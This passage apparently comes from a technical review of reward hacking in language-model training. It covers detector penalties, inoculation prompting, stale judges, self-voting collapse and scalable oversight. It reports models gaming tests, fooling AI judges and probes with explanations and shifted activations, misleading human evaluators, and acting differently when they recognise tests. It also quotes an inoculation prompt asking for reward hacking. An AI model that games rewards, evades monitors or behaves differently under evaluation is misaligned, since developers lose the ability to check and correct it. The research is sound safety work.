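| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

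Using more directions lets the model learn more but also makes gaming easier. With one direction, the model had not fully adopted the loophole after 400 steps, but with five or ten it avoided it only until about step 200. The batch sizes imply that two epochs take about 190 steps, so the last column stops just before step 200.

Deng and colleagues call their study preliminary, and it covers one model and one loophole. Their method needs clean training data and cannot stop gaming that lies in a trusted direction. Gradient regularisation may have done poorly because the task and settings were different, or because the loophole in the prompt is the kind of broad, wrong peak that Ackermann and colleagues warned about.

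### Penalising or discarding flagged attempts

If developers can detect gaming, they can subtract a penalty from the reward for flagged attempts or remove those attempts from the training data. The result of either method depends on what the detector misses.

Suppose a coding agent can edit the tests, write code that returns the expected answers only for the test inputs (hard-coding), or make an honest attempt, which passes the tests 30% of the time. A detector flags 90% of edited tests, 20% of hard-coding and 5% of honest attempts. Passing earns 1, failing earns 0, and a flag subtracts a penalty.

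| Behaviour | Flagged | Average reward, penalty of 2 | Average reward, penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests | 90% | −0.8 | −3.5 |
| Hard-coding the answers | 20% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Honest attempt | 5% | 0.2 | 0.05 |

With a penalty of 2, the agent stops editing tests and learns to hard-code. Suppose 100 attempts at the start of training include 30 edited tests, 10 hard-coded answers and 60 honest tries. The detector would flag 32. If all 100 attempts at the end of training are hard-coded, the detector would flag 20. A developer who watches only the number of flags will think gaming has declined, when it has risen from 40% to 100% of attempts.

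A penalty of 5 makes honest work the best choice, but false alarms lower its average reward to 0.05. The agent therefore gains almost nothing by working honestly instead of submitting an empty patch.

Discarding flagged attempts works even less well in this example. About 68 attempts remain, including 3 that edited the tests and 8 that hard-coded answers. Each of those 11 scores 1, above the average of about 0.41, so training reinforces both kinds of gaming.

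A detector trained on one kind of gaming can transfer better to some kinds than to others. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a detector on one kind of gaming and tested it on others, measuring how often it rated a gamed answer as more suspicious than an honest one (random guessing would score 50%). The figure was 75% to 77% between sycophancy and padded answers, but 55% to 62% when one of the two kinds was code gaming. Even so, a system trained on sycophancy lowered code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%.

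### The ICLR comparison

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalizing gamed responses, discarding them, and inoculation prompting, which means asking the model to game the reward during training. It tests these methods on the run_tests() task and on a simulated medical conversation in which the model earns part of its reward for agreeing with the patient. The best methods produced models that performed about as well as ones trained without the loophole, with no significant increase in gaming.

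According to the write-up of the coding task, penalties kept gaming at about 0% with a perfect detector, while discarding allowed 0.9%. Discarding left some gaming because the model could solve a problem correctly and still replace run_tests(). Those answers stayed in the training data, so the model learned to replace the function more often.

The other detectors made mistakes. One was a probe, a small classifier that looks for signs of gaming in the model's internal activity. Although it was only about 80% accurate, using it to penalize answers prevented gaming in all three runs. With a simulated detector that was 90% accurate and made random errors, one run ended in gaming, and the average gaming rate was 15%. An AI judge was right only about half the time during training, but it flagged most of the gamed answers, so penalties based on it still gave some protection. When the team used the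 same judge to discard answers, two of three runs ended in gaming. However, penalties reduced coding ability more than discarding did, and at the same detector accuracy, models trained by discarding scored 2.3 points higher.

A single run can show anywhere from almost no gaming to 60%, so three runs are too few to be sure of much. The follow-up used ten runs for each setup and trained the model for twice as long. Most runs ended in gaming, whether the penalty came from a probe or an AI judge. The new probe was trained on other kinds of data, whereas the earlier one was trained on examples of the same loophole. When Wong and colleagues went back to a probe trained on this loophole, it suppressed gaming again. A probe that works well against a trick the developers have already seen may therefore work poorly against a new one.

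### How models get past detectors

In the follow-up, the model learned to fool the AI judge with explanations. The share of gamed answers with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% without a judge to 29% with one. The share that printed labelled test cases, which made the replaced function look like a real check, rose from 5% to 21%.

The model first produced gamed answers that the probe already missed. Later, its internal activity also shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores for the same text. Discarding flagged answers prevented the second change but not the first.

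Random detector errors did less damage than consistent ones. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors that were 70% or 90% accurate, with random errors, and these did at least as well as real detectors that were equally or more accurate. With the 90% version, gaming earned about 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, and the model had no pattern of mistakes to learn. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work in training. Four AI judges scored about the same beforehand, but the more capable ones generally worked better once the model trained against them.

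In 2020, Uesato and colleagues reported an extreme case of an agent learning to evade a tampering detector. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. When they penalized a new agent for detected tampering and ended any episode the detector flagged, the agent learned to avoid detection by moving each block a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, compared with 78% for an agent trained without the detector.

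In the follow-up, stronger penalties suppressed more gaming but could also ruin the model. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and twice the size of the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) suggests a more targeted penalty. Its better variant shrinks the advantage rather than subtracting a fixed amount from it, and does so mainly for suspicious attempts that earned a high reward. Those attempts do the most to spread gaming, so failed attempts can go almost unpenalized.

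Wong and colleagues combined easier problems, a more sensitive threshold and a stronger judge. In the medical task, this reduced gaming by 23.2 points compared with no detector, to the level of training without the loophole, without reducing performance. In a third task, writing biographies, the model could get more reward by inventing facts. The same changes lowered gaming there by 86.2 points, while an improved probe lowered it by only 9. Wong and colleagues nevertheless warn that no method fully removed gaming without affecting performance, which fits the coding results better than the medical ones.

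The model was trained without written reasoning. Developers who penalise signs of gaming in a model's reasoning risk making that reasoning less informative without stopping the gaming.

Filtering can work better before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned gaming from its fine-tuning examples. Removing the examples that showed gaming kept it near zero throughout the later training. Penalties during reinforcement learning also brought gaming below 20% and let real performance recover. But to find the examples to remove, a developer must check more than whether the tests passed.

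### Asking for the behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting leaves the loophole and the reward in place. During training, developers add an instruction that permits or requests gaming. One version in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) says "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and explains that this will help the developers find weaknesses. The model games the tests and earns its reward. Before release, the developers remove the instruction.

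Telling the model during training to game the reward is meant to teach it to game when asked, rather than in general. Without that instruction, each rewarded trick also teaches the model to do something its developers don't want, whereas with it the trick counts as following instructions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the method as cutting the link between the flawed reward and behaviour after release. The paper tests a related idea, labelling the training data with how each answer was evaluated, but only in two small experiments.

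The best evidence is about whether cheating leads to wider misbehaviour. *Steering RL Training* cites Anthropic's finding that inoculation prompting kept a large model that learned to cheat on coding tasks from becoming misaligned in other ways. That experiment did not measure whether the model still cheated on coding tasks once the inoculation prompt was removed.

Results on gaming itself are mixed. In the run_tests() task, some inoculated models rarely gamed the tests after the instruction was removed, while others did so almost every time. The most protective prompt described the loophole explicitly, but it also reduced coding ability the most. In *Countdown-Code*, prompting suppressed gaming faster than penalties did but preserved less of the model's real performance. According to Anthropic's own account of the method, prompts that draw out the most gaming tend to inoculate best, but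 the relationship is noisy, so it is hard to choose a prompt in advance. Anthropic also found that longer training weakened the effect in some cases.

Vili Kohonen argues that developers should not use inoculation against gaming, because it addresses how the model generalises from rewarded gaming and not the gaming itself. This fits the coding results. If a model spends its training replacing run_tests(), it gets less practice at solving problems, whatever its prompt.

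A second objection is that the inoculation prompt may have to be very specific. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* found only one prompt that worked, and it borrowed heavily from the prompt used to create the training data. A developer who knows a loophole that well could usually close it. Inoculation would be most valuable against unknown tricks, which are the hardest to describe. Even a model that looks safe after inoculation can misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data, as Dubiński and colleagues found.

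*Shallow Beliefs* found that training the model on invented documents, instead of adding a prompt, did not inoculate it. *Reporting tasks as reward hackable* proposes letting the model report a loophole instead of asking it to exploit one. Judges would check each report against how the model actually beats the test, and developers could then close the loophole. The model could game the reports too, so the proposal includes some tasks that developers are confident are secure, and penalises the model for reporting them as hackable.

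## Signals that go stale or stop distinguishing good from bad

A reward would eventually become less useful even if developers closed every loophole. As a coding agent improves, more of its patches get the same score, so the scores are less useful for telling which patches are better. The patches also become less like those the judge was trained on, so the scores become less accurate. Both can happen without any cheating, much as Meyer and Gupta's "positive learning" makes an indicator less useful when employees get better at their jobs.

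### Eight attempts with the same score

Because GRPO only compares attempts with one another, it learns nothing from a bug when all eight attempts get the same score. When each attempt passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of this is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

| Pass rate | Chance that all eight score the same | Groups run for each useful one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 3 |
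| 50% | 0.8% | 1 |
| 80% | 17% | 1.2 |
| 95% | 66% | 3 |
| 99% | 92% | 13 |

At a 99% pass rate, developers need an average of about 104 attempts to get one useful group of eight, meaning one with both passes and failures. Larger groups help only a little, since a group of 32 attempts would still have no failures 72% of the time.

Harder bugs restore the signal because the agent passes some attempts and fails others. Bugs that are too hard don't help, since an agent with a 5% pass rate usually fails all eight attempts.

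A finer score can separate patches that all pass, for example by also measuring how fast the repaired program runs. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which enlarges small differences. If seven patches score 0.90 and one scores 0.91, the higher-scoring patch gets an advantage of about 2.65, the same as a single pass among seven failures. GRPO reinforces that patch just as strongly even if the 0.01 difference is noise.

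Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured how often a group of answers to the same open-ended prompt received identical scores. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote both the answers and the rubrics, and a separate AI judge used the rubrics to score the answers. Training alternated between improving the answers and the rubrics on a fixed schedule. Up to step 800, between 27% and 32% of prompts produced groups with identical scores, compared with 44% at step 1,000. The model's average on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000.

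A better rubric helps when the answers differ and the old rubric could not separate them, but not when the model has written nearly the same answer eight times.

### Reward models that meet unfamiliar work

A reward model learns from an earlier policy's answers. If those answers were all patches to single files, the reward model has no data on the larger redesigns that a better agent begins to submit. It still scores each redesign, and training uses that score to update the agent.

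The obvious remedy is to collect new preferences on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested how much this helps. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a larger reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, replaced human raters as the source of true scores. Wolf and colleagues trained much smaller reward models on its preference labels and optimised a 410-million-parameter language model against them. They ran this cycle four times, each time collecting new preferences on answers to 1,000 instructions.

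In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergences. Training each new reward model on the preferences from every round so far worked best. Using only the newest preferences, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well. Progress slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

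A better reward model did not fix a policy that had already overoptimised. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarting every round from the original model was most reliable, although it discards whatever the policy had learned. Developers who replace an outdated reward model should therefore also consider reverting to an earlier policy.

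The models were small, and the rater was simulated. Human raters get tired and change their minds, so the new preferences would be noisier. Each round would also take longer.

### Changing the rubric during training

A retrained judge starts to go stale again as soon as training resumes. Some newer methods therefore change the judge while the policy is learning. RACE, a method by Chen and colleagues, changes the judge when its scores stop separating the answers.

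In RACE, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters scores them against a rubric. If the scores differ enough, RACE uses them to update the model. If both the scores and the answers are nearly the same, it ignores all eight answers. If the scores are nearly the same but the answers differ, it stores the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as an example of a rubric that failed.

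RACE also tracks the share of prompts where all the answers score high with almost no spread. When a moving average of that share gets too large, RACE stops updating the policy and trains the model to write better rubrics. It goes back to the policy when the rubrics stop improving. A new rubric earns

$$\text{clip}\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\ 0.05)},\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

where *m* is the score of the stored high answer minus the score of the stored low one, and "clip" keeps the result between −1 and 1. Suppose the old rubric gave the two answers 0.81 and 0.80. A new rubric that gives them 0.84 and 0.80 earns 0.8, and one that reverses those two scores earns −0.8.

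After 500 policy updates, the model trained with RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM, the method with the fixed schedule, and 71.0 for fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1. When Chen and colleagues kept RACE's filtering of groups but switched between answers and rubrics on a fixed schedule, the average fell to 71.3, so the timing seems to matter. Under RACE, 24.5% of groups still had identical scores, but this share did not keep rising during training.

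A weakness of RACE is that it decides which of two stored answers is better using the old rubric, which could hardly separate them. If the old difference was noise, a new rubric is rewarded for enlarging that noise. The rubrics did improve somewhat on RewardBench 2, a test of how well a judge recognises better answers, where RACE scored 49.2 and EvoLM 46.0. But the score was 65.7 when GPT-5.4 applied RACE's rubrics instead of the small judge, so a stronger judge made far more difference than a better rubric.

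### Changing the whole scoring system

In *EvoRS*, both the rubric and the scoring method can change. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a new criterion may do little if the scoring method stays the same. For example, an answer with invented statistics can still get a high overall score after someone adds a criterion about evidence, whereas a separate penalty could catch it.

Every five training steps, an AI designer in EvoRS reads recent answers and the scores each part of the reward system gave them. If it finds a clear fault, it proposes several repairs. These can change the criteria, the scoring method (such as a checklist or a penalty) or the rule for combining scores. EvoRS then applies the old system and each proposal to the same recent answers. It adopts the proposal that best corrects the fault without disturbing scores that were already useful, and keeps the old system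 if no proposal is better.

Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on writing and roleplay. Three AI models not used in training rated the results. To count gamed answers, a separate check used patterns that the designer never saw.

| Reward system | Writing quality | Writing: gamed | Roleplay quality | Roleplay: gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
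| RLAIF: one fixed rubric per task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| RaR: a fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| RLER: criteria added from current answers | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| OpenRS: rubrics built from comparing answers | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

EvoRS improved writing by 2.1 points and roleplay by 4.8. In writing, it beat the next-best method by less than half a point, so its main benefit there is less gaming. In roleplay, every other method made the model worse than before training.

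Li and colleagues also started a new run with the final reward system from EvoRS and kept it fixed throughout. Roleplay quality was 60.6, slightly below that of the untrained model. One possible reason is that the final system targets faults that appear only late in training. Another is that a fixed system gives the policy more time to learn the system's weaknesses. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that developers cannot get the same benefit by designing a thorough reward system once.

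Neither method updates the model that does the scoring. If that model consistently scores confident mistakes above cautious correct answers, a new rubric may not change this, and neither method has a source of correct answers that would reveal the problem.

### When a model votes on its own answers

Some methods, such as majority voting, need neither a separate judge nor a supplied correct answer. In majority voting, a model answers a question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. This often works at first, because a model's most common answer is more likely to be right than a single attempt.

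If the most common answer is wrong, though, training reinforces it. Suppose a coding agent choosing between two diagnoses of a bug picks the right one 40% of the time. In a group of three attempts, the majority is right only 35% of the time, so the average update favours the wrong diagnosis and makes the next majority even less likely to be right. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Co-RL* that with two possible answers, the probability of the right one rises to 1 if it starts above a half and falls to 0 if it starts below. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that this kind of reward drives a model towards its most likely answer.

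Training then saturates because every attempt matches the vote, and a wrong answer goes uncorrected. However, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that incorrect majority votes can still improve a model's reasoning.

Training on more problems can make the collapse more likely. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites a study by He and colleagues in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. In the worst cases, a model gives the same answer to every problem.

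Ding's explanation is that some parameters affect the answer to one problem, while others affect all of them, such as a general preference for answering "yes". With *N* problems, each problem gets only 1/*N* of the training, but the shared preference collects a contribution from every problem. Adding problems therefore slows down the learning of separate answers without slowing the shared preference. If the model becomes confident in its separate answers soon enough, the shared preference can no longer overturn them. In Ding's simulations with two answers and groups of three, the model collapses when

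$$\lambda^2 N \ln\frac{F^*}{F(a)} > 2.6 \text{ (approximately)}$$

λ measures how strongly the shared preference affects each answer, and F is voting's average push towards the majority answer. F(a) is that push at the model's starting confidence, and F\* is its largest value, reached when the model gives its preferred answer 79% of the time.

With λ = 0.1, a model that starts by giving its preferred answers 62% of the time can train on about 500 problems before it collapses, and one that starts at 73% can train on about 4,500. If it starts above 79%, a small shared preference shrinks and the model does not collapse, however many problems there are. A model that is confident enough to avoid this collapse can still be wrong, because it keeps its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

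In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Ding also tried a bonus for varied answers, but the network collapsed in a different way and still lost accuracy. The network collapsed more often than the theory predicted, so the limits above are only illustrations.

### Two models that score each other

Co-RL, a method from Yang and colleagues, trains two models on the same questions and rewards each for matching the other's majority answer. If there are two possible answers and the models learn at the same rate, both end up right when their initial chances of being right add up to more than 1, and both end up wrong when the total is less than 1.

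Suppose one model is right 90% of the time on half the problems and 20% of the time on the rest, and a second model has the opposite strengths. Each would end up right on half the problems if it voted alone, but both would end up right on all of them if they scored each other, because 0.9 + 0.2 is more than 1.

But if the figures were 80% and 10%, each model alone would still end up right on half the problems, and the pair would end up wrong on all of them. So pairing helps only if the models tend to be more confident when right than when wrong.

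Pairing helped in the experiments. The version below uses models from different families and rephrases the questions for one of them. The scores are averages over seven tests of mathematics, code and science.

| Model | Before training | Own majority vote | Other model's vote | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
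| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Co-RL did slightly better than training on correct answers, but this is weak evidence that labels are unnecessary, because the differences are less than 2 points and most of the seven tests were not mathematics, while all the training problems were. On MATH-500, a mathematics test, the larger Qwen model scored 76.8% when trained on correct answers and 76.4% with Co-RL.

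The danger of training a model on its own votes is also greater than the table shows. At the end of training, the Co-RL versions of the two larger models scored about 22 points higher on MATH-500 than the versions trained on their own votes. In the reported benchmark results, the gap for Qwen2.5-7B is only 2 points, which suggests that those results come from a version saved before the collapse.

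Across 12 runs, pairs of models that agreed less tended to improve more. After training, pairs from the same family agreed on 79.8% of majority answers, and pairs from different families on 68.4%. Rephrasing the questions for one model lowered this to 60.4%. These results fit the earlier finding that reward models built from one pretrained model share many of its mistakes. Yang and colleagues also found that, with the same total computing budget, the combined answers of Co-RL pairs scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher than those of separately trained models.

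### Partners that suit only each other

Training two things together can also make them work well only as a pair. Some agents have a skill bank, a collection of written instructions on topics such as reproducing a crash, and read the relevant skills before each task. Training improves the policy and the bank together, and tends to keep a change to a skill if it helps the current policy.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, tested four such methods in six settings. They kept each trained policy fixed and had another language model rewrite the skills. One rewrite changed the wording but kept the meaning, another removed necessary steps or added irrelevant ones, and a third gave a wrong strategy. The most damaging rewrite in each setting lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 points and erased 52% to 93% of the benefit of having skills.

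An agent trained with ReSkill completed 63.3% of household tasks in ALFWorld without skills and 76.9% with its own skill bank. After a harmless rewording of the skills, it completed 64.3%. In three of the six settings, this rewording hurt performance more than missing steps or wrong advice did. It changed the result of 13% to 23% of tasks, compared with 6% to 8% for random variation between runs. The policies seem to have learned to rely on the exact wording of their skills.

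Feng and colleagues attribute this to the rule for accepting changes. If training always keeps the wording that works best for the current policy, other wordings with the same meaning can only do as well or worse. In five of the six settings, the policy became more sensitive to at least one kind of rewrite during training.

The measure of success was whether the agent completed the task, which is much harder to dispute than a vote. This measure was still incomplete, because training and evaluation used only the agent's own skill bank. Training on many reworded versions of the bank might help, but Feng and colleagues have not tested this. A policy and a judge that change together might adapt to each other in the same way, so it matters that Li and colleagues used other models to rate EvoRS's results.

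### How many outside answers are needed

Votes alone don't show whether the majority is right. If an agent gives one diagnosis 60% of the time and another 40%, the rewards are the same whichever diagnosis is correct. Adding a second model doesn't remove this problem. Co-RL works when the models' earlier training has already made them right more often, or more confidently, than they are wrong. Somebody has to check at least some answers against an outside source, such as a proof, a test or what happened to users.

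One can estimate how many from the simplest case in Ding's theory, with two possible diagnoses and groups of three. Suppose an agent sees many bugs of the same kind, and everything it learns from one bug carries over to the others. It picks the right diagnosis with probability *p*, which is less than a half. Developers supply the correct diagnosis for a share *f* of the bugs, and the agent votes on the rest. On a scale where a correct label has a push of 1 towards the right diagnosis, a vote has a push of 2*p* − 1, which is negative. Training moves towards the right diagnosis if

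$$f + (1-f)(2p-1) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad f > \frac{1-2p}{2-2p}$$

Developers need to label more than one bug in six if the agent is right 40% of the time, and more than 44% of bugs if it is right 10% of the time. With larger groups, the majority is wrong more consistently, so the required share rises towards a half. An agent that is right more than half the time needs no labels to improve, but developers cannot tell whether it is that accurate without labelling some bugs.

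What an agent learns from one bug rarely carries over completely to others, so a real agent would need labels for each kind of bug on which its usual answer is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, in experiments with small models, training on an AI judge's scores alone sometimes collapsed, and adding a verifiable reward on labelled problems generally prevented this. Attempts to stabilise training without labels sometimes produced only zero rewards, and they lowered performance in runs that had not been gaming the reward. But the benefit of labels did not always extend to unlabelled problems, where the model occasionally kept gaming the reward while its rewards on the labelled ones looked reasonable.

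## Judging a system more capable than its judge

A correct label can stop a wrong majority from reinforcing itself, but someone has to know which label is correct. A developer can check a coding agent's diagnosis of a simple bug, but when nobody on the team understands the bug, the developer may have to judge the diagnosis mostly by whether it sounds right.

Suppose a reviewer approves every sound patch. One agent writes 60 sound patches and 40 faulty ones, and the reviewer catches 90% of the faulty ones. The reviewer therefore approves 64 patches, of which 4 (6%) are faulty. A better agent writes 80 sound patches and 20 faulty ones, but its mistakes are subtler, and the reviewer catches only 40% of them. The reviewer approves 92 of this agent's patches, of which 12 (13%) are faulty. The reviewer's approval is thus a less reliable sign of a good patch when the better agent wrote it.

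Training can widen this gap because it also reinforces the faulty patches that the reviewer approves. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that closer scrutiny will uncover less misbehaviour once systems develop situational awareness, meaning knowledge of their own circumstances, such as whether they are being tested.

### Larger agents and a flawed reward

In an early experiment, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) kept flawed rewards fixed and made the agents more capable. For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, and for an Atari game, and trained neural networks of very different sizes on each. Larger networks earned less true reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the true reward fell abruptly at a certain size.

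One of those four was the reward for average traffic speed that Laidlaw and colleagues later studied. Smaller networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Only larger networks learned to block the ramp, which lengthened the average commute. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning that larger ones would block the ramp.

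Capabilities other than size also mattered. When Pan and colleagues gave the cars finer control over their acceleration, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. But greater capability sometimes helped. In the Atari game, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, which was the true objective. These rewards were fixed formulas, so the experiment shows that capable agents find more loopholes, but not that they can mislead a person.

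### Training on human approval

In a pilot study for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people checking programs relied mostly on a few simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program. The team therefore rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on inputs of their choice.

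A second task used multiple-choice questions about long stories. The model chose an answer and argued for it, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. The reward model was trained either on judgements of such arguments or on general chat preferences.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
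| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Story questions, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed. With the specialised reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become careless. Those programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests, but incorrect programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

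The experiment had serious flaws, though. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The model being trained could therefore rarely learn to be right. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could score only how convincing an argument sounded.

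Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using complete stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. The programming task had a milder truncation problem. The experiment cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code whether or not such code misled anyone.

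The table is therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people. It is better evidence of what happens when the judge cannot evaluate the work. A reward model that has not read the story is in much the same position as a reviewer who does not understand the bug, since both can score only how the answer looks. Training a model against such a judge made people worse at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

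### When to overrule the model

Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an encouraging early result. People who answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than either the chatbot or people working alone.

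Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data in *Confirmation bias* and found a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well overall by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the chatbot's. This strategy helps less as models learn more of what people know, and it does not require anyone to spot a bad argument.

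In one study, 192 people answered questions outside their expertise with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. They knew it was usually right. Some first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

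Overruling a good model is risky. Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 75 right, and a person overrules it on 20. If the person chose those 20 at random, they would correct about 5 mistakes and spoil about 15 right answers. Overruling is better than accepting every answer only if more than half of the overruled answers were wrong, which is over twice the model's error rate of 25%. This gets harder as models improve. If the model gets 95 right, more than half of the overruled answers must still be wrong, which is over ten times its error rate.

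### When the system recognises a test

A judge can also score every test correctly and still learn little about how a system behaves in use, because the system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a coding agent games 30% of its real tasks but never games a test it recognises. If it recognises 90% of tests, developers will measure a gaming rate of 3%. If a more capable version recognises 99%, they will measure 0.3%, even though it games real tasks just as often.

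Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, describes a related problem in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He says that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently during training than in production. Cursor therefore makes its simulated computers as realistic as it can. His remark is evidence that the problem occurs in a commercial training run, but he gives no figures for how common it is. The model could behave this way without reasoning about being tested, because a habit that training has tied to some feature of the simulated computers would have the same effect.

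Realistic tests can still leave out the situation that matters. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its audits before release had not found signs of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted scope. It says finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult.

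### Christiano's condition

When Paul Christiano set out the problem of designing rewards, he assumed that the judge is smarter than the system. If the judge also knows more than the system about what makes an action good, the system can best predict its score by working out how good its action really is. It then gains nothing by trying to make the score differ from the action's real quality.

A judge can be more intelligent than the system it judges and still fail to evaluate its work correctly. Suppose a system has to draw an original picture and instead copies an existing one with small changes. The system needs to have seen only that picture, but the judge might have to compare the result with every existing picture to detect the copying. Similarly, a coding agent can copy a function from a project whose licence forbids it. A much better programmer might not notice, because the agent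 has information about where the code came from that the programmer lacks.

The judge could look at how the agent produced its work, for example which files it opened. This fails if the agent memorised the function during earlier training. Developers could also train the agent to point out what the judge should know, such as a similarity to existing code. But an agent that scores well by hiding the similarity loses reward by reporting it, so Christiano thinks training one system both to do the work and to report what the judge should know would need a new approach.

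The judge can be a person with more time, better tools or AI assistants, as long as the combination knows more about the quality of the work than the system does.

### Where checking is easier than doing

A formal proof is written so that a program can check every step against fixed rules. The checker can be far simpler than the system that found the proof, and persuasive wording does not affect it, so this kind of task does not require a judge more capable than the system.

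A proof checker verifies only the statement as written. Suppose a developer asks for proof that a sorting function always returns a list in order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and the checker will not detect that this requirement is missing. For a large program, deciding what to prove may be as hard as judging the program itself.

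Checking work tends to be easier than doing it when one small piece of evidence settles the question. For example, a single input that crashes a program proves that it has a bug. Checking can be harder when the judge has to establish that something is absent, such as a hidden fault or a copied function. Even a thousand inputs that work do not prove that a program has no bugs. Checking can also be harder when the judge has to predict whether other programmers will be able to maintain the code in two years.

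### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that developers ask to find faults in another model's work. It looks for a small piece of evidence that would settle whether the work is sound, and the judge reads its criticism before giving a score. Developers can also train the critic by rewarding it when its criticism helps the judge reach the right verdict. If a critic reports that a patch fails on 29 February, the reviewer can check by running the program with that date, without having to trust the critic or understand the whole patch.

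Critiques written by a stronger model do not always help a weaker judge much. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) compared ways to use a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. One method trained the stronger model to write critiques for the weaker one. Two researchers spent seven days tuning this and three other methods on the task of choosing the better of two chat answers. The best of the four closed only 23% of the gap between the weak judge and a strong model trained on correct labels.

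The main objection is that the same weak judge decides the critic's reward. A critic gains nothing by inventing a fault if the judge can run the input that supposedly fails. But if the critic says a design will be hard to extend, the judge has to go by whether that sounds right, so training can reward persuasive complaints about good work. A critic's failure to find faults is also weak evidence that the work is sound, especially when the critic and the system come from the same model and may share blind spots. Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most tests of AI assistance for human judges had not used errors subtle enough to mislead people.

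### Splitting the task

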